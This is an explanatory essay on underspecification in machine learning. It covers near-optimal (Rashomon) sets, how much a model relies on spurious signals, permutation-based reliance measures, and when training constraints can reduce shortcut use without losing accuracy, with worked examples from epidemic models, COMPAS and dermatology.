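# When training data permit a model to rely on a spurious signal but do not require it, and what constraints on training can change

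## How a model is specified, trained and tested, and what this leaves open

In machine learning, underspecification means that one procedure for building a model can return many different models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues defined it this way in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022; first version posted November 2020) and found it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

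The condition matters most when the data contain a misleading cue, one that accompanies the right answer in the training examples but may not do so later. Some of the equally good models may rely on the cue heavily and others hardly at all. If the data do not require heavy reliance, the people who train the model may be able to reduce it without losing accuracy.

### The parts of a training pipeline

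A predictor is a single function from inputs to outputs, and a pipeline is the full procedure for training and validating one. Suppose a team wants a program to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. The team first chooses a model specification, or architecture, such as a neural network with a certain number of layers, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights gives a function, so the specification defines a class of functions, F, and training picks one member.

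To choose the weights, the team needs a training set (photographs with correct labels) and a loss, which is a formula for how bad an output is, given the label. A search procedure, almost always some version of gradient descent, starts from one setting of the weights and changes them step by step in whichever direction lowers the average loss on the training set. The team rarely has a reason to prefer one starting point or one order of the photographs to another, so it leaves both to a random number generator, which starts from a number called the random seed. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the seed influences the finished model mainly through the initial weights and the order of the training batches. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) adds hardware to the list of arbitrary choices that can affect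 the finished model.

Before training, the team sets aside some photographs at random, and it tests the predictor on them after training. Because the split is random, these held-out photographs follow the same distribution as the training photographs, and each is an independent draw from it. Such examples are called independent and identically distributed (iid), and a predictor's iid performance is its score on fresh examples of this kind.

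### What a held-out score measures

The quantity the team would like to know is the expected error, or risk, of its predictor f:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is a randomly drawn input, Y is its correct label, ℓ measures the error on one example, and E is the average over the whole distribution. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the share of photographs the predictor would get wrong in an endless supply of similar ones. Nobody can observe R(f), so the team estimates it from the average error on the held-out photographs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which the estimate is valid: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

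*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives a standard bound that can be used to decide how many held-out examples are enough. With m held-out examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the measured error by no more than √(ln(2/δ) / 2m). For 10,000 photographs and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 1.4 percentage points. The bound assumes that the team uses the test set once. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that if the team tries many predictors on the same test set and keeps the best one, that predictor's measured error will be too low, sometimes by a lot.

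This guarantee is strong, but it covers only average error on data like the training data, not how the predictor arrives at its answers. Two predictors can have the same R(f) while using entirely different parts of the photograph. A larger iid test would measure both errors more precisely but still give no reason to prefer either predictor.

It helps to have a name for all the predictors that pass. Let f* be the predictor in F with the lowest risk, and let ε be a small tolerance. The near-optimal set is then

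F(ε) = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R(f*) + ε }

Many authors call the near-optimal set the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, say the tolerance is usually a drop of 1 to 3 per cent in accuracy. They also point out that teams routinely produce such sets without meaning to, when they try several seeds or settings and get models of about the same quality. A pipeline is underspecified when its near-optimal set contains predictors that behave differently outside the training distribution.

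### Core and spurious signals

Most photographs of cows show them on grass, and most photographs of camels show them on sand. The shape of the animal is a core signal, meaning that its relation to the label holds wherever the team intends to use the program. The background is a spurious signal, meaning that it is correlated with the label in the training photographs but may not be when the program is used. A program that depends on the background will tend to label a cow in the desert "camel".

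The word "spurious" has a stricter meaning in statistics, where it refers to any correlation that is not causal. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the word and found that few use the causal definition. Most judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, holds up on new data, matches what a person would use, or causes harm. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a program that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might keep doing fairly well. If a spurious signal is defined as one that fails in use, then whether a signal is spurious depends on where the program will be used, and grass would be a good signal for a program used only on one dairy farm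 and in one desert.

A model does not necessarily use a spurious signal in its training data, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves the word "shortcut" for cases in which a model bases its decisions on one. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. All three rules pass an iid test because the held-out pictures have the same layout. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around.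 They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the picture, could not have taken this shortcut, so a model's specification can sometimes exclude a rule that the data permit.

Moving the shapes was a stress test, which is an evaluation on inputs altered or selected to find out whether a predictor uses a given signal. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists three common forms. For the cow program, the team could take photographs like those used in training and compute the score separately for the few that show cows on sand (a subgroup analysis), collect photographs from another country (a distribution-shift evaluation), or paste the same cow onto grass and onto sand and compare the outputs (a contrastive evaluation). *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026)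 takes from D'Amour and colleagues the lesson that a predictor's credibility must be judged by such tests rather than by held-out accuracy, and works out the smallest test that can decide between two candidates.

### An epidemic with more than one explanation

With millions of weights it is hard to see a near-optimal set. D'Amour and colleagues therefore open with a model that has only two parameters, the standard SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. One parameter is the transmission rate β, roughly the number of people a patient infects per day when everybody is still susceptible. The other is D, the number of days a patient stays infectious. If s and i are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, the infected share changes at the rate

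di/dt = βsi − i/D

Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the equation reduces to di/dt = (β − 1/D)i. The number of infected people then grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early case counts contain no other usable information about β and D. If the counts show growth of 0.3 a day, the model fits them with β = 0.5 and D = 5 (0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3) or with β = 0.4 and D = 10 (0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3). In both cases ten patients become about 200 after ten days. Both pairs would also pass a test on early days held out from the fitting.

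The later course of the epidemic depends on a different combination, the product βD. This is the reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects in a fully susceptible population. The growth rate alone is not enough to recover it, according to *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020). The reproduction number is 2.5 for the first pair and 4 for the second. *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic* (2025) gives formulas for the peak and final size of an unchecked SIR epidemic, which produce the following two forecasts.

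| | β = 0.5, D = 5 | β = 0.4, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reproduction number | 2.5 | 4 |
| Share infected at the peak | 23% | 40% |
| Share ever infected | 89% | 98% |
| Cut in transmission that stops early growth | 60% | 75% |

A health ministry would plan quite differently for these two epidemics. Every other pair with β = 0.3 + 1/D fits the early counts too, so the near-optimal set is a curve, and along it the reproduction number is 1 + 0.3D. An infectious period of twenty days would make it 7.

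The pair that gradient descent returns depends on where it starts, because the loss is flat along the curve and the search stops at the first point it reaches there. If the search adjusts β and D directly, a small change in D alters the growth rate by only 1/D² as much as an equal change in β, which is 0.04 as much at five days and 0.01 at ten. Nearly all the adjustment therefore falls on β, and D stays close to its starting value. Whoever set that value has largely determined the forecast, probably without knowing it.

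The tie is an artefact of the approximation, since s is never exactly 1. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) explain in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* that noise-free counts would single out one pair of parameters even before the peak. But real counts are noisy. Melikechi and colleagues simulated 1,000 noisy records of an epidemic with a reproduction number of 3 and fitted the model to each. The fitted parameters lay tightly along a line on which the growth rate was constant, and the estimated reproduction numbers ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the records continued until more than half the population had caught the disease. They chose heavy noise for illustration (a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day in a population of ten million). The simulation still shows why the definition of the near-optimal set needs a tolerance, since data can fail to separate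 predictors that do not tie exactly.

Information other than case counts can distinguish between explanations that fit the counts equally well. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) describes the same problem for a slower outbreak, in which infectious periods of 14, 28 and 42 days fit the same growth curve with reproduction numbers of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 respectively. It notes that the growth rate determines the reproduction number once doctors know how infectiousness is distributed over the course of the illness.

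Neural networks show the same pattern on a larger scale. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks that differed only in their random seed on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities. The final losses all fell within a band of 5 per cent. They then trained each network further on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that join cities. Each training example took its cities either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, and the main test mixed the two. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, while the median network scored 0.89 on new unmixed questions. Choosing a network for its low loss after the first round of training would have helped little, since 2 of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did best on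 the mixed questions, about what a random draw would give. The setting is artificial, and lower loss did correlate weakly with later success (r = −0.41), but most of the variation had some other source.

### The claim about constraints

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. They found that how much it depended on signals from the hospital's routines varied with the random seed. They argued that neither the model specification nor the training data "enforced" this dependence, so suitable constraints could modulate it. They expected that such constraints need not reduce performance on data from the same distribution as the training data.

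Every predictor in the near-optimal set has an error within ε of the best. A training constraint is any added requirement on the inputs, the data, the loss or the internal representations that narrows which predictors training can return. If the set contains a predictor that makes little use of the spurious signal, and a constraint leads training to it, that predictor's iid error is at most ε above the best.

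In the epidemic model, fixing D at ten days does not worsen the fit, because a pair with D = 10 was already on the curve of pairs that fit the early counts equally well. Fixing β at 0.2 ruins the fit, because every pair on the curve has a β above 0.3. Similarly, if the best iid predictor has to use the spurious signal, preventing a model from using that signal worsens its iid performance. Even a constraint that preserves the fit can be wrong. If patients in fact stay infectious for five days, fixing D at ten still fits the early counts as well as before but gives the wrong forecast.

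## What it means to rely on a signal, and how wide the permitted range can be

Testing D'Amour and colleagues' claim about how much a model depends on a signal requires a way to measure that dependence. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) provides one, adapted from a method that the statistician Leo Breiman used for random forests. The analyst computes a trained predictor's error on a set of labelled examples, then randomly swaps the values of one signal between examples, leaves everything else unchanged, and computes the error again without retraining. For the cow program, this would mean cutting each animal out of its photograph and pasting it onto the background of another photograph picked at random. The backgrounds would appear in the same proportions as before but would no longer carry any information about the animal.

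Fisher and colleagues call the ratio of the two errors model reliance:

MR(f) = (error of f with the signal swapped) / (ordinary error of f)

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means the error doubles. Because the ordinary error is in the denominator, the same increase in error gives a higher ratio for a more accurate predictor. An error that rises from 1 to 3 per cent gives a reliance of 3, while one that rises from 10 to 12 per cent gives 1.2. Some researchers therefore use the difference between the two errors, for which 0 means no reliance.

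### An example with two signals

Let the core signal C be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be C plus random noise with mean zero and variance 0.25. The spurious signal S is also +1 or −1. The available predictors are

f(C, S) = (1 − a)C + aS, with a between 0 and 1

The number a is the weight on the spurious signal. A predictor with a = 0 ignores S, and one with a = 1 ignores C. The loss is the squared difference between output and label.

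Suppose S equals C in every training example. Then the output is C for every value of a, and every predictor has an error of 0.25, all of it from the noise.

After S is swapped between examples, it still matches C half the time, and in those cases the output does not change. In the other half S equals −C, so the output is (1 − 2a)C, which is off by 2a and adds 4a² to the squared error. The average error is therefore 0.25 + 2a², and dividing by the original error of 0.25 gives a reliance of 1 + 8a². Reliance is 1 for the predictor that ignores S (a = 0), 3 at a = 0.5, and 9 for the predictor that uses only S (a = 1).

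If S reverses when the predictor goes into use, so that it always equals −C, every output is off by 2a and the error is 0.25 + 4a². At a = 0 the error is still 0.25, but at a = 1 it is 4.25, seventeen times the error on the iid test. A later section, on why training often settles on the spurious signal, covers what determines a in practice.

### The range over all good predictors

Reliance describes one predictor. To describe the prediction problem, Fisher and colleagues take the lowest and highest reliance found anywhere in the near-optimal set, and call the result model class reliance. This is the range of reliance:

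[ min MR(f), max MR(f) ] over all f in F(ε)

The tolerance ε is measured from a reference model chosen in advance, since nobody knows which predictor is truly the best. The range does not depend on the training algorithm, because it covers every good predictor in the class, including those that no ordinary training run would return.

If the minimum is well above 1, every good predictor relies on the signal, so a constraint that removes the reliance must reduce accuracy by more than the tolerance allows. If the maximum is close to 1, the data rule out heavy reliance and no constraint is needed. If the interval runs from about 1 to something much higher, the data permit heavy reliance but do not require it. D'Amour and colleagues' claim is about signals of this third kind, and it requires in particular that the minimum be low.

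In the example with S always equal to C, the range is 1 to 9, which is as wide as the class allows. A few counterexamples in the training data quickly narrow it. If S differs from C in a share p of the training examples, the ordinary error becomes 0.25 + 4pa², so using S now increases the error. With p at 5 per cent, the error is 0.25 + 0.2a². Under a tolerance of 0.01, a can then be at most about 0.22 and reliance at most about 1.35. The table gives the same calculation for other shares.

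| Training examples in which S and C differ | Largest a within the tolerance | Range of reliance | Error of that predictor if S reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 to 9 | 4.25 |
| 0.25% | 1 | 1 to 8.7 | 4.25 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 to 2.9 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 1 to 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 1 to 1.06 | 0.30 |

With one counterexample in 400, a can still take any value in its range, but with one in 20 it is confined to a small part of that range. The cut-off depends on the tolerance. If the analyst raises the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.025, which is 10 per cent of the best predictor's error, the maximum in the 5 per cent row rises from 1.35 to about 1.8.

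The maximum of 9 depends on both the data and the class of predictors the analyst chose to consider. The example limits a to values between 0 and 1. Without that limit, because S always equals C, the predictor 3S − 2C also fits perfectly, and its reliance on S is 73.

### Race and sex in a recidivism score

Fisher and colleagues applied the range to COMPAS, a score of the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. They could not swap inputs in COMPAS itself because its formula is secret. So they took public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and studied models that use five facts about each defendant to predict the COMPAS violent-recidivism score, not actual reoffending. They used 500 records to define a flexible class of regression models and train a reference model, and the other 2,873 to estimate reliance. They set the tolerance at 10 per cent of the error.

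The range was 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex together, and 1.77 to 3.61 for age, number of priors and whether the current charge was a felony. Every good imitation of COMPAS in this class must therefore rely on the second group. Reliance on race and sex is optional within modest limits, because a model that ignores both can imitate the score about as well as one whose error rises by 56 per cent when they are swapped. The reference model's reliance on race and sex was only 1.09, and an analyst who looked at that model alone could not have known that equally acceptable models go up to 1.56.

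To allow for sampling error, they repeated the calculation on resampled data, which widened the intervals to 1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96. Drawing a conclusion about COMPAS also requires assuming that the class contains at least one good model that relies on each group as much as COMPAS does. This is weaker than assuming that COMPAS itself belongs to the class, but nobody outside the company can check it. The limits they set on the models' complexity also meant that no model in the class, good or bad, had a reliance above 3.61, so the true reliance of COMPAS on age and criminal record could be higher.

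### Using a signal, encoding it and reconstructing it

Reliance is a property of a predictor's outputs. It is easily confused with encoding, which means that a signal can be read off a network's internal activations, usually by training a small second model called a probe. A network could have one internal unit equal to C and another equal to S, with a last layer that gives the second unit a weight of zero. A probe would recover S perfectly, yet swapping S would change nothing and the reliance would be 1. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the signal. When S always equals C, it is no evidence at all, because any network that computes C has also computed S, and a probe tested on iid data would succeed equally well at a = 0 and at a = 1.

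A predictor can also depend on a signal that it never receives. Suppose the team deletes S from the inputs, but the data contain a proxy P that always equals S. The predictor (1 − a)C + aP gives the same outputs as before and fails in the same way if S and P reverse together. Its reliance on S is now 1, because S is no longer an input. Treating S and P as one signal and swapping them together gives 1 + 8a² again. Fisher and colleagues allow this by letting the signal be any group of inputs, but the analyst has to know which inputs belong in the group.

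That is hard to settle in the COMPAS case. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, so the worry is that it relies on proxies for race. Fisher and colleagues mention prior misdemeanour convictions. These may partly stand in for race, because arrest rates for minor offences differ between groups, but they also predict risk reasonably well. The section on constraints that name the unwanted signal describes a similar hospital case, in which the signal is the time of day.

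*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which an input can be irrelevant. One is that the predictor's output never changes with the input. Another is that the input adds no information about the label once the other inputs are known. A third is that the best achievable error is no higher without the input. In the two-signal example with S always equal to C, S is irrelevant in the second and third senses whatever the value of a, but in the first sense only when a = 0.

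For the same reason, it is misleading to judge an input's importance by deleting it, retraining, and seeing how much the error grows, as many analysts do. Fisher and colleagues point out that this compares two different models and doesn't measure how much either one relies on the input. In the two-signal example, the retrained model would use C and have an error of 0.25, so S would appear unimportant even if the original predictor had used only S.

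### The objection from impossible inputs

A well-known weakness of swapping is that it can create records unlike any in the training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, observe that if a model's inputs include gender and pregnancy, swapping pregnancy between records produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model's outputs for pregnant men depend on how it extrapolates, and the reliance score averages over those outputs.

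They tested how much this matters on data simulated from a known formula with ten inputs. The first two inputs were strongly correlated (0.9) and had the same true weight as three others. Swapping should have ranked these five equally, and with linear models it did. With random forests and small neural networks, it ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input whose true weight was 20 per cent larger. They also proved that for a linear model fitted by least squares, swapping an input raises the squared error by twice its squared weight times its variance, whether or not the inputs are correlated. The 2a² in the two-signal example follows from this rule.

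That example was therefore safe. Half of the swapped examples pair C with −C, which never happens in training, but the formula (1 − a)C + aS fixes the output there. A flexible network has no such formula, so it could match C on every training example and return any number when C and S differ.

The objection is strongest when swapped errors are used to learn about the world. Hooker and Mentch compared the scores with the true weights, and by that standard the scores for the forests were wrong. But reliance is meant to describe the predictor, and the scores were informative about the forests, which did respond to the correlated inputs in regions without data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, cite a proof that a closely related index, also based on free swapping, is zero exactly when the predictor does not depend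 on the input. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take a similar position in a dispute about Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. They argue on causal grounds that the right way to drop an input is to average over its values regardless of what the other inputs are.

It also matters why a combination is missing from the training data. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children, for whom no user will ever need a prediction. Photographs of cows on sand are also missing, or nearly so, but they are the ones on which the cow program would fail. Since a spurious signal may stop matching the label once the predictor is in use, the predictor may later meet many of the combinations that swapping creates. The objection therefore does not defeat the definition for such signals, as long as the analyst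 checks that the swapped examples could occur. Even then, the score is an average over one particular mixture of matched and mismatched cases. Swapping S in the example breaks its match with C half the time, whereas a full reversal breaks it every time, which is why a reliance of 9 went with a seventeenfold increase in error.

Fisher and colleagues anticipated the problem and proposed measuring conditional reliance instead, where the analyst swaps a signal only between examples that agree on all the other inputs. If a model predicts promotions from age and wealth, for instance, the analyst swaps wealth only between people of the same age. This avoids creating impossible people, and it measures how much the model relies on information that only wealth provides.

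However, conditional reliance is a poor way to find out whether a given predictor uses a spurious signal, though it is a good way to find out whether accuracy needs that signal. If S always equals C, examples that agree on C also agree on S, so swapping changes nothing and conditional reliance is 1 for every a, even for the predictor that ignores C. It is still exactly 1 if S differs from C in 5 per cent of cases, because S carries no information about the label beyond what C provides. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) makes the general point that conditional swapping can badly understate importance when inputs are highly correlated, and that it estimates the same quantity as deleting the input and retraining.

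Conditional reliance is also hard to estimate, since few examples agree exactly on every other input. The original method predicts the signal from the other inputs and swaps only the prediction errors. Borgonovo, Rudin and colleagues show that this too can produce points outside the range of the data, and they fix the problem by first converting each input to a normal scale. An analyst who prefers ordinary swapping can use the statistical test in *TRIP* (2025) to detect when extrapolation may be inflating the scores.

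### How far researchers can compute the range

Finding the minimum and maximum means searching the whole near-optimal set, and how feasible that is depends on the class of models. For linear models and the kernel regressions in the COMPAS study, Fisher and colleagues find the model that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary error and swapped error, and adjust the weight until that model only just meets the tolerance. This avoids listing the set, and each step is a standard optimisation problem. They left neural networks as an open problem because nobody can guarantee finding even the single best network.

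The range can be computed exactly for sparse decision trees, which classify by a short series of yes-or-no questions. There are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees with ten yes-or-no inputs and at most four levels of questions. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, nonetheless listed every near-optimal one on real datasets. Their program builds trees piece by piece and checks whether a partial tree would still be too inaccurate if its unfinished branches made as few errors as the data allow. If so, it discards every tree that starts that way. Researchers can then compute the range for any input by going through the full list, which can be enormous. One setting on COMPAS data gave 10¹² trees.

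Later work has mainly made this faster. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) lists the trees from best to worst, so that a user can stop at any point, and cuts the running time by up to a factor of a hundred. The computation that exact methods require still grows exponentially with tree depth and the number of inputs. To keep it manageable, *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) limited its trees to a depth of three and kept only the first eight variables of most datasets.

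Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, give up exactness for speed. Their method took 35 seconds on a dataset with 472 yes-or-no inputs, while the method of Arslan and colleagues took more than 34 hours. Where they could compare its results with the exact list, it found over 98 per cent of the trees on average. That is reassuring for most purposes, but a range depends only on the two trees with the lowest and highest reliance, and the method could miss either.

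*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) studies linear-type models that may use only a few of many inputs. With 1,000 correlated inputs, it saves a pool of 1,000 near-optimal models and records the lowest and highest reliance on each input across the pool. Two neighbouring inputs were nearly interchangeable, which a single fitted model would not have shown because it would have included only one of them.

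Even a range computed exactly applies to only one sample of data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 resamples from a set of 124 observations and listed the near-optimal trees for each. The number of trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. On the scale where 0 means no reliance, the range for one variable was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would have concluded from the first resample that the data permit reliance on the variable but do not require it, and from the second that they do require it. Donnelly and colleagues recommend averaging over many resamples. The dataset was very small, and larger ones should give steadier results, but a range reported without allowance for sampling error deserves suspicion.

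There is still no exact method for neural networks. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) calls full enumeration infeasible even for multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of network, and lists the usual substitutes: retraining many times, perturbing the weights of a trained network, or switching off some of its units at random. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, used pools of 100 trained networks. They found that having more near-optimal networks in a pool did not reliably mean more disagreement between those networks, so how much good models differ has to be measured separately from how many there are.

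A pool of this kind gives only a lower bound on the width of the range. In the two-signal example with S always equal to C, gradient descent does not change the starting value of a, for the same reason as in the epidemic model. If a team started every run near a = 0.5, a hundred runs would all give a reliance of about 3, and the team might conclude that the data require reliance on S, although the true range is 1 to 9. One accurate network with low reliance is enough to prove that the data do not require reliance on a signal, but high reliance in every run may only reflect how the team trained the networks.

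## Signals the data demand and signals they only permit

If a spurious signal carries information about the label that the core signal lacks, there is a structural conflict: the best iid predictor uses the spurious signal, and removing it raises the error. If the spurious signal adds no such information, a predictor can ignore it without losing accuracy, so the training data allow its use but don't require it. D'Amour and colleagues' claim about constraints concerns this second kind of signal, so it matters which kind a team has.

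### Ink marks beside skin lesions

The usual example of a structural conflict comes from dermatology, where doctors mark some suspicious lesions with purple surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) examined how these marks affect a melanoma-recognition network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The network rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there was ink beside them, and its specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly passes) dropped significantly, according to the summary in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*.

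A doctor who marks a lesion may know things that the photograph does not show. For example, the same summary mentions that feeling a lesion helps a doctor estimate how thick a melanoma is. A network that uses the ink therefore relies partly on the doctor's judgement. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the marks would not be there in actual use, when the network is supposed to contribute to that judgement.

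Suppose that 30 per cent of the lesions that look ambiguous in a photograph are malignant, and that doctors mark 80 per cent of the malignant ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Then 77 per cent of the marked lesions are malignant, compared with 9 per cent of the unmarked ones. A predictor that ignores the marks does best by calling every ambiguous lesion harmless, and is wrong 30 per cent of the time. A predictor that follows the marks is wrong 13 per cent of the time. But in a clinic where nobody has marked any lesions yet, the predictor that follows the marks would estimate the risk of malignancy at 9 per cent for every ambiguous lesion, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

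Rulers work in the same way. *CAMEO* (2026) notes that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the picture correlates with malignancy for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks.

Calling the ink a structural conflict assumes that the ink added information beyond what was visible in the training photographs. Winkler and colleagues showed that the network relied on the ink, but not that the ink added such information. If doctors had marked lesions only because of features visible in the photograph, a network could in principle have ignored the ink and been just as accurate. D'Amour and colleagues say only that the doctors may have used other information.

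### The two cases as conditions on the data

Let Y be the label, C the core signal and S the spurious signal. The two cases differ in one condition on the training distribution:

Structural conflict: Y is not independent of S given C

Permitted reliance: Y is independent of S given C

Independence given C means that, among examples with the same C, knowing S does not help to predict Y. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average label given everything the predictor receives, E[Y | C, S]. If the independence holds, this equals E[Y | C], and a predictor can drop S for free. Otherwise, the lowest error achievable without S exceeds the lowest error achievable with it by

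E[ (E[Y | C, S] − E[Y | C])² ]

This is zero in the earlier two-signal example, where the label was C plus noise unrelated to S.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) build the conflict into their definition of a spurious signal. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, they call a feature spurious only if it carries information in training that the core feature lacks, and carries none when the model is in use. By that definition, grass is not spurious if the animal's shape is always enough to identify it.

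Their own case does meet the definition. Tanaka and colleagues predicted which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem from numerical descriptions of it. Both algorithms respond only to the order of the values they find, so the spacing between values cannot affect which one does better. On ordinary test problems, a model given all the descriptions reached an R² of 0.85 (1 is perfect prediction), while a model restricted to descriptions that ignore spacing reached 0.45. When they stretched the spacing without changing the order, the full model fell to 0.23 and the restricted one stayed at 0.45.

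The spacing was therefore useful in training, and removing it hurt the model's performance, partly because the core descriptions were poorly chosen. When Tanaka and colleagues recomputed all the descriptions from ranks, which also removes the spacing, the model scored 0.66 on both sets of problems. How much the data require a spurious signal depends on how well the remaining inputs capture the core one.

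### Combinations missing from the data

If Y is independent of S given C, a predictor can ignore S, but training will not necessarily produce one that does. For the data to rule out reliance on S, they must contain examples in which S and C come apart. Statisticians who study causes call the relevant requirement positivity:

P(S = s | C = c) > 0 for every pair (c, s) that can occur in use

D'Amour and colleagues describe underspecified failures as a lack of positivity. If the training distribution contains no cows on sand, a predictor can return any answer for a cow on sand without changing its risk R(f). A very small positive probability has almost the same effect in practice. In the two-signal example, the range of reliance was nearly as wide with one counterexample in 400 as with no counterexamples.

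When S always equals C, Y is also independent of C given S. Nothing in the photographs then shows that the animal's shape is the core signal and the grass the spurious one; the team knows this from other sources. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about their stars and moons, where no network could have inferred from the training pictures that shape was the intended rule.

Collecting more data helps only if the new data contain the missing combinations. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of synthetic speech. In a standard training corpus, the silent parts of real and synthetic recordings differ, so a detector can easily use silence to tell them apart. When the researchers added a newer corpus, silence separated the two classes even more strongly, because the new training recordings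 had the same flaw.

### Whether identical runs fail in the same way

In a structural conflict, the training data determine the best output for every combination they cover, and these outputs depend on S. Every well-trained run should come close to those outputs and show the same defect. Without positivity, the outputs for missing combinations can depend on the random seed, so runs with equal iid error may behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues rely on this difference. In the experiments described in the next section, they found that their models' scores differed from one another on stress tests instead of all falling equally.

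When every run fails in the same way, however, the cause may be a structural conflict or the team's training procedure. The procedure may have such a strong inductive bias (a preference for one predictor over others that fit equally well) that the seed hardly matters. Telling these two causes apart requires data whose structure is known.

### Nearly perfect correlation

Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) built such data in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*. They simulated eight kinds of event, each with a sound and a "video", which was a short list of numbers in which the objects' appearance was easier to read than the event. The sound depended on the event and its distance, not on the objects' appearance. In training, the appearance matched the event with probability ρ and was random otherwise. They trained a small network to predict the sound from the video, then tested it on videos in which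 appearance and event were unrelated. The table gives its squared error on that test.

| Training steps | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.90 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

In a related set of runs, the error on ordinary test videos was about 0.001 at every correlation, so an iid test would not have revealed the shortcut. Longer training removed the shortcut at correlations up to 0.95, nearly removed it at 0.99, though only after all 6,000 steps, and entrenched it at 1. At 0.99, fewer than one example in a hundred is a mismatch. With batches of 256 examples, training includes about 900 mismatches in 400 steps and about 13,000 in 6,000. Stopping early would leave a model that depended heavily on appearance, even though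 the data were enough to correct it.

Xu and colleagues prove that at ρ = 1, a predictor that uses only the appearance and one that uses only the event both achieve the lowest possible training error, so nothing in the data corrects reliance on the appearance. The same can happen in one part of a dataset. When four of the eight events always had their own appearance and the other four had random ones, the network failed only on the first four (a typical error of 0.049, against 0.0012 on the others).

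These results also show that a network can fail in every run even when the training data permit a good predictor, so uniform failure can be mistaken for a structural conflict. Across five seeds at ρ = 1, the error on the altered videos averaged 0.183, with a standard deviation of only 0.003. Using a network 400 times larger did not help. But when Xu and colleagues penalised the original network for changing its predicted sound when only the appearance changed, the error fell to 0.0011, and the ordinary error stayed at 0.0010.

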